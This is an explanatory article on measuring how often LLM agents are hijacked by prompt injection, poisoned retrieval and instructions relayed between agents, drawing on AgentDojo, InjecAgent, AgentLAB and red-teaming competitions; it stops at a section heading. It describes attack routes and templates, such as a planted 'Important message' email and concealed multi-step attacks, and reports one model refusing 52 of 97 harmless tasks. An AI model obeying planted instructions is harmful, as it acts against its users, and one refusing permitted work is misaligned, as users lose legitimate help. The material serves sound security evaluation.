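# How vulnerable LLM agents are to prompt injection, poisoned retrieval and instructions from other agents: the measurements and their limits

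## How agents are hijacked and how success is counted

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model does what the attacker wants instead of what its developer or user asked for. The consequences are worst for agents, which are language models that work on a task by choosing actions, called tool calls, and using the results to decide what to do next. An agent might search a mailbox, open a file or send a message. While a chatbot that follows an injected instruction writes something it should not, an agent may send the contents of the mailbox to a stranger. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also defines an agent as keeping state from one turn to the next and potentially exchanging messages with other agents. Attackers can leave text in both the stored state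 and the messages.

Researchers have reported success rates from 0% to above 80% for such attacks. The model's vulnerability is only one of the factors that affect these rates.

### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. That sequence can contain the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the body of an email, and the model computes the next token from all of it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares this with an older attack, SQL injection, in which attackers broke into databases by typing commands into web forms that expected a name or a date. Programmers can prevent this by sending the database its command separately from the form's contents, so that the database engine cannot run the contents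 as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully close the gap, and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges can induce to use them on their behalf.

Developers use special markers to show where the user's words begin and where a tool's output begins, and they train the model to give some parts of the input more authority than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how these labels affect the model's internal activations. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a small classifier to recover the label from the activations, so that the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then put an entire conversation about gardening,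 including the model's own written reasoning, under the user's label. The classifier still gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning, the same as under the correct labels, and only a 2% probability of being user text. The style of the text outweighed its label, and the same happened in other models when the researchers labeled text in a user's style as tool output, which is how an agent would receive an email written to sound like a request from the user.

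Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave an early warning that prompt injection could endanger users who type nothing malicious themselves. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to a human reader, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had the page open beside it. They also foresaw mail assistants that would read a planted message and send it on to others. Their demonstrations were qualitative, and attempts to measure how often such attacks succeed came later.

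### Three routes to the same action

Suppose a firm runs an assistant over a shared mailbox. Employees ask it to summarise the day's mail. It can also book the meeting room, but the developer has told it to do so only for meetings the office manager has approved. An attacker wants the room for the whole of Friday. The goal is trivial, but as in a more serious attack, the assistant would take an action with effects outside the conversation, without a request from anyone entitled to make one.

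In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction, wording it to get around the developer's rule. The victims are the firm and whoever needed the room on Friday. The misplaced trust is in the user, who has some authority over the assistant but not enough to override that rule. Chu describes the usual ranking of sources: the developer first, then the operator who deploys the system, then the user, and last the environment, meaning whatever the agent's tools bring back.

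Indirect prompt injection requires no access to the assistant. The attacker emails the instruction to the shared address. When an employee asks for the usual summary, the assistant fetches the mail and receives the instruction as part of a tool's output. Here the user is honest and is a victim along with the firm. The assistant trusts the document too much, treating text from the lowest-ranked source as an order. Attackers can use any store that the agent reads in the same way. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document store and adds them to the model's input. A poisoned entry in such a store, or in the agent's long-term memory, is a retrieval backdoor if it causes harmful behaviour when a query retrieves it, though some authors reserve the term for entries that need a special trigger.

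The last route needs a multi-agent system, in which several agents exchange messages or delegate work to one another. Suppose the assistant is split into an orchestrator, which takes the employee's request and holds the booking tool, and a sub-agent, which reads the mail and reports back. The attacker sends the same email. The sub-agent copies the instruction into its report, perhaps rephrased as a finding that the room needs booking, and the orchestrator books it. The attacker is still the outside sender and the victims are still the employee and the firm, but the orchestrator's misplaced trust is in its own sub-agent. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes such a case, in which a compliance agent reads an instruction in a tool's response and passes a tainted approval to the orchestrator, which forwards it without a second check. Filters at the edge of the system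 do not inspect that internal message. An attack that works because one agent obeys a harmful request relayed by another is called an inter-agent trust exploit. Boundary laundering is the change in the message's status along the way, from untrusted data to trusted instruction.

A study's threat model is the set of assumptions it makes about what the attacker knows, can change and wants. An employer can't infer much about the risk from strangers who can only send email from a success rate measured for attackers who type directly to the agent.

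### One test from start to finish

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test environment that several later studies reuse. In one of its tests, adapted here to the mailbox, the experimenter sets an honest task, "summarise today's mail", and an attacker's goal, a booking for Friday, and writes a short program for each to check whether it was achieved. One email in the simulated mailbox, which the agent must open to do the honest task, has a placeholder that the experimenter fills with the planted text. The agent runs until it finishes, calling tools and reading what they return. The two programs then inspect the agent's answer and the state of the simulated office, including whether the calendar holds a booking for Friday.

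The judge is the component that decides whether the attack succeeded. It may be a program, as here, or a model or a person. Debenedetti and colleagues built a benchmark by pairing every honest task with every attacker's goal in the same environment. This produced 629 pairs: 40 × 6 for office work, 21 × 5 for a messaging service, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking.

Such a set yields two figures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested units that count as successful attacks. Benign utility is the share of honest tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. Without benign utility, the ASR can mislead badly, because an agent that is unable to book a room will also fail to book one for an attacker. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, on ten trivial tasks that required tools, and it failed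 all ten. Shaw therefore lists the model's security as unmeasurable, since the ASR alone would make it look excellent. Debenedetti and colleagues also report utility under attack, the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the honest task with no harmful side effects.

The judge's rule can change the ASR greatly. Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attack runs under two rules. The first counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, which gave an ASR of 21.7%. The second also required the details of the call, such as the recipient's address, to match the attacker's goal, and the ASR fell to 1.2%. In the mailbox example, the first rule would count the assistant as hijacked for booking the room for an approved meeting.

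That rule was a mistake, but researchers also reasonably disagree about what counts as success. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, included partial compliance, such as a transfer that reached the attacker's account with the wrong subject line. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, this gave the open model Qwen3-8B an ASR of 48%, compared with 34% under the benchmark's own rule, which counts an attack only if it fully achieves the attacker's goal.

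When the outcome of an attack is a piece of prose, a program cannot easily check it, so many experimenters use a language model as the judge. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, accepted this risk but obtained two independent judgments of each response and sent disagreements to further review. They counted an attack as successful only if the response visibly carried out the attacker's request, not if the agent merely quoted the planted text, translated it or warned the user about it. Judges can still disagree about borderline cases. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), a test of agent software over 14,560 runs, two judges gave similar rates of full success (5.6% and 5.3%) but differed more on partial compliance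 (2.0% and 7.3%).

### Delivery and compliance

A planted instruction can fail because the agent never reads it, or because the agent reads it and carries on with the honest task. Delivery is the reading and compliance is the obeying, and the two multiply:

P(success) = P(delivered) × P(obeyed given delivered)

The equation holds as long as the agent does not perform the attacker's action for reasons unrelated to the planted text. An experimenter can check this by running the agent without that text.

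Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, counted the two factors separately. The experiment used 20 scenarios, each designed around a chain of three tools, and placed the text in the output of the first, second or third. Without planted text the agent never took the attacker's action. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024:

| Tool whose output held the text | Runs | Delivered | Obeyed | P(obeyed given delivered) | ASR |
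|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 18 | 12 | 67% | 60% |
| Second | 20 | 7 | 4 | 57% | 20% |
| Third | 20 | 7 | 2 | 29% | 10% |

The ASR falls by two thirds between the first row and the second because fewer injections were delivered. The agent often had its answer after one tool call and never opened the second source. Compliance barely changes, and with seven deliveries the difference between 57% and 67% is not meaningful, so the drop in ASR doesn't show that the model resists instructions better once it is well into a task. The third row may show some real resistance, though two cases out of seven are thin evidence for it. Rashidi also inferred delivery from the number of tools the agent had called, which is only a proxy because in one scenario the agent called the third tool first.

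Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed no planted instruction in Rashidi's experiment. But when the instruction was in the first tool's output, the model called no tools in 9 of the 20 runs, so only the other 11 are evidence of resistance. The 95% confidence interval for zero successful attacks extends up to 16% with 20 runs and up to 26% with 11.

Test software can also fail to deliver attacks without anyone noticing. Shaw audited a benchmark that inserted the planted text only if a free-text field matched one of four fixed phrases. In 39 of 43 attack scenarios it did not match, and the software ran the agent on default content without raising an error and counted every run as an attack. The benchmark still reported an ASR of 62.8% for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, because it also scored by tool name and because the default content included one crude injection that the agent met repeatedly. In Shaw's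 repaired version, the model reached the planted text in 41 of 43 scenarios and obeyed none of it. The two results come from different attacks as well as different scoring, since the repaired attacks were subtler than the crude one, and Shaw does not present the 0% as proof that the model is safe.

Gupta and Tembey distinguish between whether an injection is present, whether the model recognises it and whether the attack succeeds. They cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had encountered an injection and its internal state showed traces of it. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk and then took a non-defensive action. A judge that gave credit for recognising the risk would have scored many of these turns as resistance.

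### Attempts, scenarios and models

An ASR also depends on its denominator, which is commonly the number of attempts, scenarios or models. A scenario or model counts as compromised if at least one attempt against it succeeds. If an attacker makes ten attempts in each of ten scenarios against a single model, and five of the hundred attempts succeed, each in a different scenario, the ASR is 5% by attempts, 50% by scenarios and 100% by models. All three are correct, which is one reason why rates from different studies may not be comparable.

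Published figures show the same gap. Paul and Nandy report that about 31% of attempts succeeded against their system of six agents, built on models from 2024, and that four of the six agents (67%) were vulnerable to at least one attack. The gap can be much wider. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse a public competition, reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, or about 19,000 per model. At that volume, a single success is enough to count a model as vulnerable but raises its rate per attempt by only about 0.005 percentage points.

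The count by scenarios depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1, ten attempts give 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

In this formula, p is the success rate for one scenario. If scenarios differ, using their average p overstates the average success rate after repeated attempts. Suppose one scenario has p = 0 and another has p = 0.2. The average is again 0.1, but after ten attempts the success rates are 0% and 89%. Their average is 45%, while the formula with p = 0.1 gives 65%. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) contains a real case. CAISI's staff tried to get an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to carry out five malicious tasks. The average success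 rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25, while the formula with p = 0.57 gives almost 100%. This is probably because the rates differed greatly between tasks and some attacks kept failing however often the staff repeated them.

Jia and colleagues measured how much scenarios differ in this respect. They replayed AgentDojo runs up to the moment when the agent reads the planted text, then let the agent continue from there four or eight times. This gives an estimate of p for each starting point s, and since delivery has already happened, it is an estimate of compliance alone. With ȳ as the overall rate of compliance, they computed

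V = Var[p(s)] / ȳ(1 − ȳ)

which is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between starting points. At V = 1 every starting point leads to compliance always or never, and further attempts gain the attacker nothing. At V = 0 all of them have the same p, and the formula works with the average. For Qwen3-8B the value was 0.91 when the model acted without writing out its reasoning first and 0.62 when it did reason. With reasoning on, the share of starting points from which some runs obeyed and others did not rose from 7% to 28%. An attacker who repeats the attempt therefore has more to gain against the reasoning version, though still less than the formula would give for its average rate.

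This variation between runs also makes a single run a poor test of any one scenario. Across the models that Jia and colleagues tested with reasoning on, two runs of the same task disagreed in 6% to 35% of cases. For Qwen3-8B, a majority vote required 3 to 11 runs to have a 90% chance of labelling a scenario correctly on three of the four task sets.

All of this applies to an attacker who repeats the same text. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies each failure and rewrites the text before the next try, so p changes from one attempt to the next.

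## Benchmarks that replay fixed attacks

Many published attack success rates come from benchmarks with a fixed set of attacks. The designers write the planted texts once, put them in a simulated office or bank, and run every agent through the same cases. The simulated attacker never learns why an attempt failed or rewrites it, so other researchers can repeat the test and compare models under identical attacks. The drawback is that the attacks stay the same while the models change. One kind of attack hijacked GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, in almost half of cases, but by 2026 its success rate against several leading models was at or near zero.

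### How 97 tasks become 949 cases

Debenedetti and colleagues started AgentDojo, the source of the mailbox test described earlier, with 629 pairs of an honest task and an attacker's goal. The office suite has since grown from 6 goals to 14, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give the larger breakdown:

| Suite | Honest tasks | Attacker's goals | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
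| Office work | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Messaging | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

Crossing tasks with goals produces many cases, but they are not independent. One travel goal requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o failed all 20 cases that use this goal, often because it did only one of the two things. The 949 cases therefore provide less information than 949 separate scenarios, and a confidence interval that ignores this is too narrow.

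The mix of suites also affects the overall ASR. In the larger version, office work makes up 59% of the cases, up from 38%, while messaging has fallen from 17% to 11%. GPT-4o's ASR in the messaging suite was 92%, perhaps because the attacker controls much of what the tools return there. An agent that is similarly weak in messaging can get a lower overall ASR on the larger version without behaving any differently.

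Each task comes with a scoring script and a reference list of tool calls that solves it. The designers used these lists to put the placeholders where an agent doing the task will look, which makes the agent more likely to see the attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes another control, in which the experimenter gives the attacker's goal to the agent as an ordinary user request. If the agent fails to achieve the goal even then, its failure to achieve it under attack is not evidence that it resisted.

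Debenedetti and colleagues filled the placeholders from templates, which are standard wrappers around the attacker's goal. They compared four templates on GPT-4o. "Important message", a note written in the user's name asking the model to do another job first, was clearly the most effective. Choosing the best of the four for each case raised the ASR by another ten percentage points. The note had an ASR of 45.8% when it referred to the model and user generically and 47.7% when it named both correctly, but only about 23% when either name was wrong.

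### Starting the attack and finishing it

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) leaves out most of the agent's run. It combines 17 legitimate user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each case begins just after the agent has called the right tool and received the planted text, so delivery is certain and the ASR measures only compliance. For the 30 instructions that aim at direct harm, such as unlocking the user's front door, an attack succeeds if the agent's next action is the harmful call. The other 32 aim to steal data, so the agent must fetch the data and then send it to the attacker. Because the tools have no working environment behind them, GPT-4 made up the output of the first step so that the agent could attempt the second.

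In the data-theft cases, Claude 2 looks about half as vulnerable as GPT-4 if the benchmark counts only completed thefts, but the two look similar if it counts every case where the agent fetched the data. The agent built on GPT-4 fetched the data in 32.7% of cases and completed the theft in 31.9%. The agent built on Claude 2 fetched the data in 26.5% and completed the theft in 14.8%.

Over all cases, GPT-4 had an attack success rate of 24%, which rose to 47% when Zhan and colleagues put a standard line of emphasis before the attacker's instruction. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to call tools reached only 7% with that line. These rates exclude outputs that made no sense or broke the required format. About 30% of the attacker's instructions, which GPT-4 had drafted, lacked a detail that the tool needed. Zhan and colleagues corrected these by hand, because an agent would have had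 to ask for the missing detail instead of acting, and the benchmark would have counted this as resistance.

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), covered more routes of attack: the user's prompt, tool outputs, the agent's memory and the developer's own instructions. They tested 13 models in ten scenarios with more than 400 tools, and counted an attack as successful if the agent used all of the attacker's tools. Shaw's audit showed that scoring by tool can be badly misleading, but that problem should be smaller when the tool belongs to the attacker and the honest task does not need it. The highest average ASR was 84.30%, but this attacker can add tools to the agent's toolkit and, for some attacks, write part of the developer's instructions. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker who can only send an email would succeed.

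Evtimov and colleagues introduced WASP in 2025 to test agents that browse the web. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) reports attack success rates of 16% to 86% for mainstream agents on WASP, but doesn't state whether an agent had to complete the attacker's task or only begin it for the attack to count. Counting only completed tasks nearly halved the rate for Claude 2 on InjecAgent, so the WASP range can't be compared with AgentDojo's figures, which count only completed goals.

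### Longer tasks and more channels

These early results all come from models that developers have since replaced. Newer benchmarks also try to make the attacks and the agents' tasks more realistic. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker work over several steps. It sets 644 malicious tasks in 28 environments, some of which come from AgentDojo. The malicious tasks are fixed, but the attack text varies. One language model plans the attack, another writes and revises it as the agent responds, and a third judges whether it has worked.

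Jiang and colleagues compared AgentDojo's "Important message" template with an attack that spreads the malicious task over up to five turns and gives a plausible reason why each step is part of the legitimate task. The attack success rate against GPT-5.1 rose from 2.1% to 21.5%, so the template alone would have understated that model's vulnerability about tenfold. The rate rose from 62.5% to 79.9% for GPT-4o, but only from 41.0% to 43.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, and it stayed at 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

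AgentLAB's overall averages are less useful because the user is the attacker in two of the five attack types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 28.9% over all five types but 14.7% over the three that reach the agent through its environment. The overall figure of 69.9% for GPT-5.1 also appears to be a mistake, since the five rates average 60.2%.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, returned to fixed attacks but chose them by first testing them on a surrogate, an agent running on GPT-5.1. They simulated more than 50 services in 14 domains, including copies of Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and wrote 2,806 benign tasks. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to find a text, and a place to put it, that would hijack the surrogate. From the attacks that worked, the researchers selected 1,998 indirect and 1,878 direct ones and replayed them unchanged against eight other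 agents.

Because of this selection, the surrogate's ASR would be close to 100%, and the rates for the other agents measure how well attacks transfer from GPT-5.1, not how often a typical attack works. The highest indirect ASR, 55.7%, was for an agent on Gemini 3 Pro rather than one on a later OpenAI model. Chen and colleagues call Claude Code, which ran on Sonnet 4.5, the most robust agent at 25.2%, but GPT-5.5 running in the agent software OpenClaw had a lower indirect ASR of 17.7%. The agent software also affects the rate. GPT-5.2 had an ASR of 46.7% in OpenAI's agent kit and 35.6% in OpenClaw.

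AgentDojo plants attack text only in tool results. Chen and colleagues also planted it in tool descriptions and in "skills", which are packaged instructions for particular jobs. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 26.7% of the time through tool results, 63.4% through tool descriptions and 83.3% through skills. The attacks differed between channels, so these rates don't isolate the effect of the channel. An attacker also needs more access to change a skill than to send an email.

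Some agents in this test made the harmful call and then refused. A judge that read only the final answer would have counted these runs as refusals. Chen and colleagues' scripts, like AgentDojo's, instead check what the agent changed.

Many injection tests also let an agent do well by ignoring every instruction it finds in a tool's output. Real work often requires following such instructions, as when a user asks an agent to work through a colleague's checklist. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues that includes helpful third-party instructions in longer shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. An agent that ignores them all should complete fewer of these tasks, even when there is no attack.

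### Old templates against new models

Fixed attacks are most useful for comparing many models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses them to compare 13 models from six providers on all four AgentDojo suites, with every run scored by the same rules. If the attacker had adapted to each model, the models would have faced different texts, and part of any difference between them might have come from the attacker's luck or effort.

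Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, made such a comparison with newer models. They joined AgentDojo tasks into ten longer ones, each with six to eight parts, and built ten coding tasks and ten workplace tasks from other benchmarks. Every agent met the attacker's goals in the same wrapper, a note much like "Important message". The rates below count only runs in which the agent read the planted text:

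| Model | AgentDojo tasks | Coding | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% | 67.0% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.2% | 14.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

On the AgentDojo tasks, attack success rates are at or near zero for six of the seven newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found similar rates on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, where none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro has not made the same progress.

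The attack's wording may explain part of the fall. The template Guo and colleagues published addresses the model as GPT-4, and in 2024 using the wrong name roughly halved the success rate of AgentDojo's note. If the other models received the same template, the comparison was somewhat unfair to the attacker. But a similar drop from 43.6% would leave about 20%, so the wrong name alone cannot explain a fall to zero.

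Once several models score zero, a benchmark can no longer rank them. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 5 both scored zero on the AgentDojo tasks, but GPT-5-mini obeyed the planted text in about a fifth of the coding and workplace runs, while Opus 5 almost never did. GPT-5-mini's AgentDojo score was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The goals and the agent software also differed between these sets, so it's unclear which difference made GPT-5-mini more vulnerable.

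### What a score near zero means

The best evidence that the attacks are out of date comes from replacing them while keeping the rest of the test. Guo and colleagues trained a small open model to write injections, rewarding it when an injection hijacked GPT-4o. They then tried the model's injections on GPT-5.4, which had not been used in training, in 30 held-out cases based on AgentDojo. The attack success rate (ASR) was 33.3%. Three standard templates planted in the same places had an ASR of 0%, although the agent read the text every time. GPT-5.4's perfect score against the templates therefore depended partly on their familiar wording.

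Results from different benchmarks suggest the same thing, though less clearly. GPT-5.5 scored 0% in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test and 17.7% in Chen and colleagues', where the attacks were newer but the tasks, channels and agent software also differed. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading their 0% as general robustness. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues noted that it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add attacks, including adaptive ones, and later studies have done so.

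Some of the improvement is probably real. Claude Sonnet 4.5's attack success rate stayed at 0% when Jiang and colleagues replaced the template with their multi-step attack, which raised GPT-5.1's rate tenfold. That is better evidence of resistance than a 0% rate against the template alone, because the multi-step attack can work on a recent model. But 25.2% of Chen and colleagues' indirect attacks succeeded against an agent running Sonnet 4.5, so it resists some kinds of attack much better than others.

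How an attack fails is also somewhat informative. When GPT-5.4 read an injection and the attack failed, it openly rejected the planted text in 33.2% of cases and ignored it in the other 66.8%. An open rejection shows that the model noticed something wrong. A model that ignores the text may have judged it untrustworthy or may simply have continued with its task, so the outcome doesn't show whether a better-written injection would have worked.

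An attack can also fail because the agent is too weak to carry it out. In Guo and colleagues' test, GPT-4o tried to comply but made mistakes in 18.0% of the failed attacks on it, while GPT-5.4 made no such attempts. GPT-4o's score therefore understates how often it complied, but weakness doesn't explain GPT-5.4's low score. The effect is much larger for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. In Chen and colleagues' customer-records domain, its ASR was 9.3%, compared with 66.4% for GPT-5.2, but it completed only 4.2% of the honest tasks. In the medical domain, where it completed 35.8% of them, its ASR was 62.1%, higher than GPT-5.2's 47.2%. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack. Readers can detect the problem from benign utility if researchers report it for each domain and not only as an average.

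Finally, a model may recognise the test. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 honest tasks in their version of AgentDojo, even with no planted text. They hypothesise that the model associates features of this environment with attacks and becomes cautious even on harmless tasks. This is plausible, since AgentDojo has been public since 2024, but the refusals could also come from a general caution about the actions involved. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by changing the names and layout of the simulated services while keeping the tasks the same.

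It is also unclear how much these refusals affected the model's ASR. Fable 5 completed 69.1% of the same honest tasks when it ran without the defences that Peters-Gill and colleagues were studying. With 52 refusals it could have completed at most 46%, so the 69.1% and the 52 refusals must come from different runs. Any such refusals under attack would lower the ASR, because an agent that declines the user's task at the start may never read the planted text. If the model refuses only because it recognises AgentDojo, users would not get that protection in an ordinary mailbox.

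## Tests with attackers who adapt

A benchmark that replays fixed attacks doesn't measure what happens when an attacker fails and tries something else. In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's office suite, where the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. It then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this model, developing them on some of the users' tasks and testing them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases on the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three suites, which they weren't designed for.

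Both rates appear to count one attempt per case, so the rise comes from better attacks rather than extra tries. Repeated attempts also help the attacker, as CAISI's test with 25 attempts per task showed. All these results are out of date, since Anthropic has replaced the model several times. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also mentions a later evaluation that found DeepSeek's models easier than leading American models to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details.

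In an adaptive test, the attacker uses feedback to revise the text and has a limited number of attempts. In the mailbox example, the attacker would email the instruction, check whether the agent had booked the room, and keep rewriting and resending the email until it had or the attempts ran out. The feedback may be only a yes or no, or it may include everything the agent wrote and every tool it called. The limit ranges from ten attempts to several hundred. An adaptive ASR therefore depends on the attacker as well as the agent.

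*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the word "adaptive" also has two meanings. Machine-learning researchers use it for an attacker who knows how the defence works, while security researchers use it for one who refines the attack by interacting with the target. An attacker can fit one definition without fitting the other.

### A competition with 464 attackers

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

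Of the 41 scenarios, 18 had agents that use tools such as email or shopping services, 15 had coding agents and 8 had agents that operate a computer screen. Each began in the middle of a conversation, just after the agent had fetched an email, file or web page for an honest user. The participant wrote one fixed part of that text. Participants could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause, including the details of the tool call. After each attempt they saw the agent's response. They did not know which model they were attacking, because the organisers had replaced the names.

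A stranger who sends an email knows much less than this. The planted text was also already in the agent's input, so the ASR measures only how often the agent complied, not how often an attack would reach it. On the other hand, the agent had only one turn to act, and the attacker could not follow up on a partial success.

Most attacks also had to stay hidden, because a user who learns what the agent has done may be able to undo it. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in 34 of the 41 scenarios a language model also scored the agent's final reply on criteria such as whether it revealed the planted instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its ASR was 8.5% because only about 53% of those attempts also passed the language model's check. For Opus 4.5, 24% passed, so its ASR of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action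 in about 2% of attempts. For a firm that would suffer the same loss whether or not the user noticed, the relevant figures are 16% and 2%.

The models look much worse when successes are counted by scenario rather than by attempt. Excluding four scenarios from a pilot round, participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 remaining scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13. Against Opus 4.5, they needed about 12,000 attempts to get roughly 60 successes.

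The models also lacked some of their usual protection. The organisers asked developers to turn off any separate filters running alongside their models, and disabled written reasoning for ten of the thirteen models.

### Family and capability

The Claude and GPT models had the lowest attack success rates, with the three Claude models between 0.5% and 1.3%. Capability predicted attack success less well than model family did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all 13 models, the correlation between GPQA score and attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3).

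Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. This seems plausible, but 13 models are too few to rule out an effect of capability. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between capability and vulnerability runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so more capable models could be much less vulnerable on average. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust. Only three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon) had more than one model in the competition, and nobody varied the training while holding everything else constant.

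### Attacks that transfer

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness to beat a robust model, and that other models share this weakness. But the 44 attacks come from the few scenarios in which Opus 4.5 failed at all, so they may instead have transferred because those scenarios were the easiest for an attacker. Comparing attacks that beat robust models with attacks that beat weaker ones in the same scenarios would help to separate the two explanations. Participants could also adapt a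 text that worked on one model for use on another, which would make attacks look more transferable than if people had written each one independently.

In the reruns, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro, a sign of progress between generations. However, the comparison favours Gemini 3 Pro, because the selection included attacks developed against the older model and none developed against the newer one.

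### The larger competition of 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger competition that Gray Swan had run in March and April 2025. Participants could also send attacks as the user.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Routes | direct and indirect | indirect only |
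| Concealment required | no | in most scenarios |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Zou and colleagues report an ASR of 27.1% for indirect attacks, 5.7% for direct attacks and 12.7% overall. The paper defines ASR as successes divided by user sessions, and a session could apparently contain several attempts. Dividing successes by attempts instead gives 3.4% overall. The 27.1% therefore can't be compared directly with the 3.2% from 2026 to judge whether agents have become safer. The 2026 rate also depends on the denominator. Participants chose 67,634 of their attempts to submit for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded.

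The 3.4% and 3.2% figures are based on different models, scenarios and definitions of success, so their similarity does not show that nothing had changed.

Comparing indirect and direct attacks within the 2025 competition is more informative. For prohibited actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the ASR was 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. The scenarios may have differed, but the size of the gap suggests that these models were more likely to follow malicious instructions in the documents they read than malicious instructions from their users.

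Zou and colleagues reported in 2025 that all 22 models they tested failed at least once on every type of harmful behaviour that participants tried to cause. They found no consistent link between capability and robustness. They warn that the attack success rate for OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because the model joined late, after participants had had weeks of practice.

### Published defences under a determined search

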